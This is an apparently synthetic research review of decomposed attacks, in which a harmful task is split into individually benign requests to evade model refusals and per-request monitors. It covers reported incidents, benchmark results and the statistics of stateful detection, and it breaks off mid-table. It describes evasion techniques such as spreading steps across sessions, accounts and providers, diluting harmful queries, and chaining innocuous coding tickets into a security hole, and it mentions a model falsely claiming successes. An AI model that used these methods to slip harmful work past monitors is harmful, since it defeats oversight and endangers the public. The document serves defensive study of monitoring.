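# Detecting harmful intent spread across many individually benign steps

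## What a decomposed attack is and what a detector can see

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train the models to refuse harmful requests. Many also run a monitor, a separate program that scans the traffic and flags or blocks whatever looks dangerous. Both safeguards mostly check one request or one conversation at a time. A decomposed attack (much of the literature calls it a "decomposition attack") exploits this by splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. The attacker asks for the pieces separately and puts the answers together afterwards.

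An obvious remedy is for the monitor to remember earlier steps. Statisticians have worked since the 1940s on tests that add up weak evidence, one observation at a time, until there is enough to decide. It is much less obvious that such a test can catch a decomposed attack early enough to matter without falsely flagging many ordinary users.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, put the definition in symbols. Take a harmful goal $h$ and a sequence of requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$. The sequence is a decomposed attack if

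$$q_1 \cup q_2 \cup \dots \cup q_k \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i,$$

that is, if the requests together accomplish $h$ and no single one of them does. The formula leaves out how the requests look. A question about detonators accomplishes nothing by itself, yet most monitors would flag it. So the term, as people use it, carries a further condition: each step has to look benign to whatever screens it.

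Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot that is not allowed to write their essays. A pupil with an essay due on the French Revolution asks for the main causes, then for an outline with four headings, then for a sample paragraph on the price of bread. The pupil next asks for a sample paragraph for each of the other three headings, and finally for help with the transitions between them. Each request is ordinary tutoring that a teacher would not object to on its own, but together they let the pupil hand in an essay that the chatbot wrote. A teacher who read all the requests in order would probably guess this, but couldn't be sure, because an honest and very anxious pupil might send the same list.

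Each of those requests is a step, meaning one request, or one action by an AI agent (a model that runs in a loop and uses software tools), that a detector can score. A stream is the time-ordered series of steps that a detector treats as coming from one source. A stateful monitor uses information from earlier steps in the stream when it scores the current one.

### Where the steps lie

If an attacker makes every request in one conversation, the monitor has access to the whole attack and only has to recognise it. Pramod and colleagues put each of their decomposed test cases in a single conversation, with three to thirteen sub-requests per case and a median of seven.

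If the pupil opens a new chat every evening, a monitor that reads one chat at a time cannot connect them, though the school still knows whose account it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which a weapons-engineering cell in northern Yemen used the company's model, Claude, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell split the work over many sessions so that none of them revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through.

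An attacker can also spread the steps across several accounts. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organizations and broke the construction of malware and phishing pages into "individually benign web-development requests". Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were malicious on their face, but the safeguards did less well once the operator split up the work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, point out that a monitor which scores one context at a time cannot, by design, detect such an attack. The accounts that belong together have to be identified before their evidence can be combined, and identifying them is a separate problem with its own methods.

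When an attacker uses several providers, no single company sees all the requests. Anthropic found a reseller platform for life scientists that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform was rerouting requests rather than splitting up a task, but Anthropic still could not see part of the work. A model on the attacker's own computer works like another provider, except that nobody monitors it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses a weak local model to assemble answers from a strong, guarded model, so the strong model's provider receives the sub-questions but never the finished product.

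### Jailbreaks, escalation and injection

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that it would normally refuse, by disguising the request or exploiting a gap in the safety training. The whole harmful request is still in the prompt, where a monitor can find it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues mapped how the open model Llama-3-8B represents various prompts internally. Jailbreak prompts landed near the harmful questions that models refuse, while the queries made by splitting up a harmful request landed mostly near benign questions. The more pieces the attacker used, the more benign the queries looked.

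Gradual escalation, such as the well-known Crescendo technique, spreads a jailbreak over a conversation. The user starts with harmless talk and moves in small steps to something the model would have refused at the outset. Because the harm appears in the last turns, a monitor that read only the end of the conversation could in principle catch it, but a decomposed attack may not end in harmful turns.

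In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from someone other than the user, through an email or web page that an agent reads while it works. The user is often the victim. The time available to a monitor also differs. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. They count a flag before the window as premature and a flag after it as too late. In their test cases, the median window is 10 messages long for decomposed attacks and 2 for injections.

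### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers have no reason to use these techniques separately, and the best-known case combines two of them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence was backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

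The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework cut each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking credentials or extracting data, and handed them to separate Claude sub-agents. Anthropic wrote that each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The whole plan stayed in the framework, which tracked the attack and collected results across sessions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

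The operators presented the jobs as routine technical work, claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. In a shorter summary for the general public, Anthropic calls this jailbreaking and lists the splitting as part of it. A request for a vulnerability scan does not look especially innocent without an explanation, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the splitting achieved and how much the cover story did. The case is therefore imperfect evidence about decomposed attacks.

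Anthropic's report says little about how the campaign was detected beyond "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". By then the deception had kept the group hidden for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic did not publish what its detector measured, how many requests it took to trigger it, or how many innocent customers it flagged. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that Anthropic found the misuse by combining evidence from separate agent sessions, which would support the case for stateful monitoring, but Anthropic's report contains no such statement. The quoted clause supports only the weaker claim that persistence exposed the group when single requests had not. An attacker who sent a few requests a day might have been much harder to notice.

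The group also tried to evade detection from the start. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such risks, testified to Congress in December 2025 that the group had used sophisticated network infrastructure to get around the company's safeguards and detection mechanisms before it was found (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Outsiders dispute much of the rest. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, objected that nobody could tell which tasks AI had actually accelerated. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports both objections,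 along with replies from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. Klein said that the company had shared the indicators privately, and he conceded that humans had built the framework, which was the hardest part. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler did not believe that attackers could get models to obey them so well when the same models frustrate everyone else. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that the low success rate might come from Claude's tendency to claim successes that had not happened, which Anthropic itself reports.

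These objections concern how autonomous and effective the campaign was. None of the four critics disputes Anthropic's account of how the work was split up, although that too rests on Anthropic's word. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats the campaign as a clear example of safety failing to compose, meaning that a group of agents can do something that no single agent appears to be doing. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the same operating model had spread beyond states to every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals.

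### The Las Vegas case

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army master sergeant, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, an instant before the vehicle exploded. The blast injured seven bystanders. Police announced six days later that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) found experts divided on how much the chatbot mattered.

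Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use the case as their opening example of a decomposed attack. They quote a press list of what Livelsberger asked about: explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case is harder to detect than the espionage campaign, and it fits the definition less neatly than they suggest, because nothing in the published accounts shows that he split his task to avoid notice. People planning anything tend to ask one question at a time. A detector that looks for signs of evasion, such as cover stories or rotating accounts, would have found nothing, and ordinary buyers also ask whether fireworks are legal.

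Some of his questions were more telling, such as what would set off certain types of explosives, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). But Tom's Hardware reported that he put the whole list to ChatGPT within about an hour, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal dates it to December 27, the day before he rented the truck. He had no criminal history, and neither the police nor the FBI had been watching him, so there was no outside suspicion for a few odd questions to add to.

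### Measuring a detector

Suppose a provider has 10,000 benign accounts and 10 attackers, and a detector produces this result:

| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign users | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector flags 8 of 10 attacks and 100 of 10,000 benign cases. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 80 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign cases it flags, is 1 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 8 in 108, or a little over 7 percent. On a benchmark with 1,000 attackers and 1,000 benign users, the same detector would flag 800 attackers and 10 benign users, and its precision would rise to almost 99 percent. Pramod and colleagues remark that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed limit on false positives,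 which does not depend on how common attackers are.

A false-positive rate also means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack as caught when the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of benign conversations and the errors are independent, a customer who holds 50 benign conversations a month has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false flag each month ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$).

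Most detectors give a score and let the operator choose the threshold. The AUC measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign case. If two attacks score 7 and 4 and three benign cases score 5, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC averages over thresholds that no operator could use in practice, and it ignores timing. The best monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on decomposed attacks reached an AUC of 0.95, but all the monitors they tested were poor at placing the first flag inside the harm window.

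A detector with a memory can add up log-likelihood ratios. The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is from an attacker than from a benign user. In the school example, suppose that requests to polish a finished paragraph make up 4 percent of cheats' requests and 2 percent of honest pupils' requests. Such a request is twice as probable from a cheat, so its log-likelihood ratio is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If there is one cheat for every thousand honest pupils, the ratios have to add up to $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats before the odds are even. Ten polishing requests are enough if they are independent observations, but that is doubtful because a pupil who asks for polish once will probably ask again.

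But a cheat mostly asks for other things. The remaining 96 percent of requests are slightly more typical of honest pupils and carry about −0.02 nats each. The average over everything that a cheat asks is the evidence per step, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$0.04 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} + 0.96 \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx 0.008 \text{ nats}.$$

At that rate the school needs about 870 requests, on average, to reach even odds, because a clue that doubles the suspicion each time it appears helps very little if it rarely appears.

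### The argument in five premises

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues describe a simple strategy in which the defender records each user's queries and the answers to them, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The strategy works against decomposed attacks only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. Each step gives something away. If attackers' requests had exactly the same distribution as everyone else's, every log-likelihood ratio would be zero, and a sum of zeros stays at zero however long the stream. Anthropic, describing a Russian buyer who used Claude to get around export controls, wrote that the requests "seem individually mundane".

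2. The evidence adds up before the harm is done. An attack of seven steps has to yield about one nat per step merely to lift odds of one in a thousand to even, which means that each step must be nearly three times as probable from an attacker as from a benign user.

3. The detector can tie the steps to one source. One account makes this easy. Several accounts make it a matter of inference, and several providers may make it impossible for any of them alone.

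4. The false alarms are affordable. Somebody has to review the 100 innocent accounts in the table, or else lock them out.

5. Attackers cannot cheaply remove the evidence. They can reword requests, mix them with unrelated work, slow down or start again under a new name. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the reseller platform for life scientists in May 2026, its operator was back within days.

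## How much splitting a task helps an attacker

A detector for decomposed attacks is worth building only if the attacks work. The first argument that they do, made in 2023, was theoretical, but tests on agents that operate real software now support it. The measured gains from splitting a task range from zero to almost 70 percentage points, and much of that range depends on what the researchers compared the split attack with.

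### The first arguments, 2023 and 2024

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded in *LLM Censorship* that a provider cannot keep a model safe by checking each output and blocking the forbidden ones. A forbidden text $w$ consists of parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that joins them, so that $w = S(\{e_1, \dots, e_n\})$. A user who knows the structure can request the parts in separate conversations, and the paper calls such requests Mosaic Prompts. Ransomware, for example, is a set of functions that can each have legitimate uses. The filter can ensure that every part is permissible, but it has no access to the structure. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots each do something innocent and together poison a person.

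In the worst case, even a filter that allows only two different outputs is too permissive, because a user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1 and extract a forbidden text bit by bit over many conversations. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the user has to know the structure in advance, and that someone who could assemble a forbidden text from single letters would already have the text. Their impossibility proof also does not cover "global" methods, which assess many inputs and outputs together, although they expected Mosaic Prompts to get past those too.

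In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Glukhov, Ziwen Han and others then turned the argument into a measurement of the forbidden information that leaks through answers that each look safe. Their test questions came from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues object that leading models answer WMDP questions when asked directly. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than one in a thousand, so an attacker would have no reason to split them.

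Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the attacker two models: a strong one for the hard but harmless parts of a task, and a weak one that rarely refuses for the easy but harmful parts. In one experiment, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus wrote secure code, and Llama 2 70B then added the hole. The pair succeeded in 43 percent of 300 test cases. Llama alone succeeded in 2 percent with a single attempt and 3 percent when it did both stages, while Claude alone never succeeded. Splitting the task therefore added very little by itself, and the gain came from the quality of Claude's code. With the same help, Mistral 7B, a weak model that was already fairly good at the task, improved from 24 to 50 percent.

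The exact percentages are not very reliable, because GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and another model wrote the tasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that strong models such as GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published.

### Misuse uplift

To measure the attack properly, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues needed questions that a weak model cannot answer and a strong model will not. Their test set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), is an attempt to supply them. They define the misuse uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

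$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes alone. The baseline is the weak model, and not a direct request to the strong one, because an attacker who meets a refusal still has the weak model to fall back on.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, and used that answer as the key. They then kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused. Finally, they kept only those that two weak models got wrong in at least four runs out of five, which left 50 biology questions. The starting number is uncertain, because an appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500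 candidates.

In the attack, the weak model Qwen2.5-7B splits a question into pieces, the strong model answers them, and Qwen reads the answers and picks an option. For an improved version, the researchers first trained Qwen on 700 examples of well-split harmless questions. They compared both versions with four jailbreak methods, allowing each method twelve calls to the strong model per question. The table gives the percentage of BSD questions that the attacker got right.

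| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Only about half of GPT-5's 49-point rise, from 1.3 to 50.6 percent, is misuse uplift. The questions have four options, and Qwen alone does about as well as chance, which is 25 percent. GPT-5 scores below chance when asked directly because a refusal scores zero. Splitting was the best method against GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o. Against the other four models, at least one jailbreak did as well or better, and o3-mini answered so many questions directly that an attacker had little left to gain.

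When splitting helps, it helps by getting around refusals. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answers anyway, splitting lowered accuracy. But splitting avoided only some refusals. GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0 percent, so more than half of the steps in these attacks were not benign enough to get an answer. An account with that many refusals would probably stand out to its provider, even if a classifier did not flag the wording.

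Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than causing real harm. Qwen saw the answer options when it split a question, and in one published example it wrote a separate question about each one. Someone trying to produce a pathogen has no list of four options that includes the right answer, and has to do laboratory work after getting the answer. The uplift was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions that the researchers made in the same way, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them to begin with.

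The uplift also depends on the weak model's own ability. When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, it answered 73 percent of the questions alone and 73 percent with GPT-5's help. Help from Gemini 2.5 Pro still raised its score by 12 points. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but its score alone was low because it refused many questions, and an attacker can remove those refusals with modest retraining. For an attacker with a good open model, then, GPT-5 added little or nothing on this test. The researchers argue, however, that a small model can also stand in, imperfectly, for a person without expertise, who may gain a lot from help that adds little to a good open model.

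### Detecting the pieces

The same study tested whether a monitor could have caught the attack. Classifiers had to distinguish pieces of the BSD questions, which the researchers labelled harmful, from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which they labelled safe. Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta's classifier for screening prompts, reached an AUC of 0.60 on these split questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the attack's output, an advantage few real defenders would have, its AUC rose to 0.76 on split questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

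Both kinds of question concern hazardous science, so the test is harder than finding an attacker among people asking for recipes or holiday plans. It also doesn't measure how often the classifier would flag those people.

For the stateful test, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries each. The monitor scores every query and keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones in a buffer. A language model then reads the buffer and labels the user. The AUC rose from 0.71 on single queries to 0.86 on users with Llama 3 70B as the reader, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard. The buffer therefore helped mainly when a capable model read it.

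An attacker can respond with dilution, that is, by mixing the harmful steps with unrelated benign ones. A monitor that reads only the latest queries fails once enough innocent ones have pushed the rest out of view. The buffer was designed to survive this, because a query with a low score never displaces one with a high score. The researchers set both detectors to a recall of 90 percent and reported the precision:

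| Share of the attacker's queries that are harmful | Precision, single queries | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The right-hand column shows a modest success at best for the buffer. The researchers read it as a success because the buffer's precision holds up while the other's collapses, but even in the top row the buffer flags about four innocent users for every attacker. They also concede that dilution increases false positives for every classifier they tried.

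The column's steadiness is also suspicious. If each attacker has sent at most 400 queries and 1 query in 4,000 is harmful, about nine attackers in ten have sent no harmful query, and no monitor could find them except by luck. The column would look much the same if the monitor had flagged users at random and about one user in six had been an attacker. The AUC of 0.86 is therefore better evidence that the buffer works than its apparent resistance to heavy dilution.

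### Agents that carry out the task

Agents that send messages and change databases can do harm directly, so testing them doesn't require multiple-choice questions. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each worded four ways. In its system, STING, one model invents a harmless-looking persona and a plan in phases. A second model leads the agent through the phases and tries again after each refusal, while two more models judge refusals and progress. Partly completed tasks receive partial credit.

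Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.0 with a single prompt and 32.3 under STING. Scores also rose for GPT-5.1 (24.3 to 34.1), Gemini 3 Flash (45.9 to 50.9), DeepSeek-V3.2 (31.2 to 61.8) and Qwen3-Next (35.1 to 72.7). Splitting the task is one of several possible causes, because STING could try ten plans of up to ten turns each and only the best one counted, while the single prompt had one attempt and no persona. Extra turns alone are evidently not enough to raise scores, since X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that other researchers designed for chatbots, scored lower than the single prompt on every agent.

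Talokar and colleagues also tested some simple defences on Qwen3-Next. A Meta classifier that checks each user message for jailbreaks lowered the score by 3.8 percent in English. A safety instruction in the agent's own prompt lowered it by 38.9 percent, but also reduced performance on benign tasks by 5.7 percent. The agent has access to the whole conversation when it applies the instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

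DecompBench isolates the effect of splitting better. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, designed its 253 tasks so that they come apart naturally. Each task began as a graph of dependent steps, such as reading a database and then posting a message, with no single step that completes the harm. GPT-4o divided the tasks into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between subtasks, as if each came from a new account, so that only files and other changes to the environment carried over. (*Magnet* (2026) keeps its subtasks apart in much the same way.) An attack succeeded only if it passed every check on the final result, and most of the checks were mechanical. All figures are percentages of tasks:

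| Agent | Refused whole | Refused when split | Completed whole | Completed when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split attacks than their smaller or older relatives. They also refused more often, but refusals account for only 32 and 26 percent of their failures, respectively. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and attribute most of the other failures to overthinking. Such failures offer no lasting protection, because a more competent successor may not make the same mistakes.

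As a weak baseline, the researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals removed. It attempted every whole task and completed none, so the misuse uplift from GPT-5.6-sol over that model is the full 48 points. But GLM-5.3 is also free to download, and it completed more split tasks than either of the two leading closed models. An attacker who ran it privately would have at least as much help, with no provider monitoring them. On these tasks, as on the BSD questions, the closed models may therefore add nothing to what the best open models offer.

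Three guard models labelled about 97 percent of the subtasks benign when they read each one alone. The other 3 percent might still help a detector that remembers earlier subtasks. If the flags were independent, an attack split into six subtasks would have about a 17 percent chance of containing at least one flagged subtask ($1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17$). Kothamasu and colleagues did not measure how often the same guards flag ordinary work, so it is unclear whether these flags would be useful.

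For agents, splitting a task may also help complete it, as well as avoid refusals. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues on a set of security puzzles, an attacker who chose each piece in light of the previous answer succeeded in 23 of 36 runs (63.9 percent). The strong model asked directly succeeded in 16 (44.4 percent), and the weak model alone in none. With so few runs, the advantage over the direct request is not a firm result. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success when the provider cannot link the pieces, at least 99 percent on the first attempt for families of tasks that the defence had not seen before.

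### Three tickets and a security hole

In *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026), the attacker writes tickets, the short work orders that software teams give to programmers and now to coding agents, rather than openly asking the model for something harmful. One chain of three tickets adds a free-form field to user records, lets users edit the field, and fixes a bug that stopped the edits from being saved. Each ticket is ordinary work, but together they let any logged-in user store any data they choose, which other parts of the program may later trust.

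The benchmark has 199 such chains, and a script attacks the finished program to check whether the security hole is real. Nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86 percent (GPT-5.3) of the chains and refused twice in total. When four of the agents received each chain as a single request, the rates fell to between 0 and 20 percent, with Claude models mostly refusing and OpenAI's mostly writing a safe version of the code. These rates don't measure how easily an attacker could plant a hole in an arbitrary program, because Steinberg and Gal started with 400 candidate chains and kept only about half, selecting those that worked.

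It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to splitting. According to the paper, the single request described the code change without telling the agent to introduce a vulnerability. But in a refusal quoted in the paper, Claude objects that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". If the single requests revealed their purpose and the tickets did not, then some of the difference came from hiding the purpose, not from splitting the task. The same doubt applies to DecompBench and BSD, where the whole task also states its harmful goal.

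The agents normally started each ticket with no record of the earlier ones. When Steinberg and Gal let them keep the whole conversation, GPT-5.3's rate of exploitable code fell by 22.6 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 15.4, Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.4 and GPT-5.4's by only 2.0. The Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed, which shows that an agent can have all the evidence in its context and still carry on with the work. Steinberg and Gal report that keeping the conversation closed about half of the gap between tickets and single requests, but their own figures for the four agents with both measurements give between 4 and 35 percent.

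Models that reviewed the combined code change did better. Ten reviewer set-ups asked for a normal review approved about a quarter of the exploitable changes on average. Access to the full program cut that to 16 percent. Five of the reviewers were also told to read the change as a professional attacker would, which lowered their miss rates to between 3.0 and 17.6 percent. With these instructions, Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, caught 88.4 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of 608 real code changes from GitHub. However, Steinberg and Gal had picked the chains with ordinary reviewers in mind, and an attacker who expected reviewers with these instructions would write different tickets.

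## How much evidence a single step gives away

The split attacks in these experiments were hard to spot, but they seldom looked exactly like ordinary traffic. GPT-5 left about half of the pieces of the BSD questions unanswered, and Llama Guard ranked harmful pieces above harmless ones slightly more often than chance. The first premise therefore holds in a weak sense for these attacks, since the steps carry some evidence, but whether a detector can use that evidence depends on how much there is.

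### Why evidence per step sets the pace

Let $p$ be the distribution of an attacker's steps and $q$ the distribution of a benign user's. The evidence per step is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

the log-likelihood ratio averaged over the steps that an attacker takes. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a detector may flag only 1 benign account in 1,000 but has to catch nearly every attacker. Its flag must then be about a thousand times more probable for an attacker than for a benign user, so the steps behind the flag have to supply about $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats on average. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, proves that the total evidence when a test stops equals the expected number of steps times the evidence per step. This holds for every stopping rule with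 a finite expected length. The expected number of steps before the detector catches an attacker is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate per account. A cleverer rule for when to stop cannot get far below this number. The formula does assume that every step is an independent draw from the same distribution, which real conversations are not.

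The order of $p$ and $q$ matters because $D(p\,\|\,q)$ limits how fast a test can catch attackers, while $D(q\,\|\,p)$, the average evidence of innocence in a benign user's step, limits how fast it can clear everyone else. *Second-Order Asymptotics of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2020) credits both limits to Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz.

### What a measured AUC is worth

Researchers who test detectors usually report an AUC and not the evidence per step. One can convert the AUC by assuming that the scores of attackers and benign users follow two normal curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

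$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad D = \frac{d^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to the AUCs that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured for Llama Guard. The last column gives the steps needed for 6.9 nats.

| Queries | Llama Guard | AUC | Separation $d$ | Nats per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split questions | as released | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.064 | 108 |
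| Split questions | trained on the attack | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Jailbreaks | as released | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Jailbreaks | trained on the attack | 0.89 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 5 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that short attacks are hard to detect. Seven steps, the median in Pramod and colleagues' test cases, would yield 3.5 nats with the trained classifier, raising odds of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 30. With the released version, seven steps would yield 0.45 nats, raising the same odds to about 1 in 640.

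The benign queries in that test also concerned hazardous science, so an attacker would be easier to pick out in ordinary traffic, though mostly at the start. If 1 benign account in 100 ever asks about hazardous biology, the first such question from an account provides up to $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats of evidence. The next one adds much less, because it mainly confirms that the user is interested in biology. After that, the detector has to distinguish attackers from biologists, and the rates in the table become relevant again.

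The assumption of normal curves matters more than it may seem to. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give a bound that does without it:

$$\text{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + V - \tfrac{1}{2}V^2.$$

Here $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate that any detector can achieve on a single step. Pinsker's inequality gives $D \ge 2V^2$. Together, the two relations imply that each step provides at least 0.022 nats of evidence for an AUC of 0.60 and 0.19 nats for an AUC of 0.76, whatever the shape of the curves. At 0.022 nats per step, the number of steps rises from 108 to about 310.

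An AUC sets no upper limit on the evidence per step. Suppose that one attacker step in five contains a giveaway that appears in only one benign step in 10,000, and that the steps are otherwise indistinguishable. The AUC is again 0.60, because four attacker steps in five score no better than chance, but the evidence per step is 1.3 nats and about five steps are enough. An AUC of 0.60 is compatible with catching an attacker after five steps or after three hundred, depending on how often benign users produce the most suspicious scores, which barely affects the AUC.

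An AUC also depends as much on the scorer as on the step. Training Llama Guard on the attack raised the estimated evidence in the split questions almost eightfold, although it was scoring the same kind of question. Reducing a step to a score can only lose evidence, so a weak score does not prove that the step was uninformative. Work on another problem suggests that better scores may matter more than better ways of combining them. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens (word fragments) a language model emits between the start of an invented passage and the alarm. The delay was 31 tokens with a simple linear score for each token, 18 with a better score, and 11 to 13 with a detector that also accumulated evidence. Accumulation accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

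### When only the combination is telling

All these calculations add up evidence across steps, assuming that each step is slightly more typical of attackers than of benign users. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, relies on the same assumption. It treats the risk score of a single turn as a weak, noisy signal that stays above the benign average for as long as the attack lasts.

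Evidence can also lie entirely in the combination of steps. Suppose there are only two possible requests, A and B, and every user makes two of them. Benign users ask for the same thing twice, and attackers ask for one of each:

| Requests in order | Benign users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
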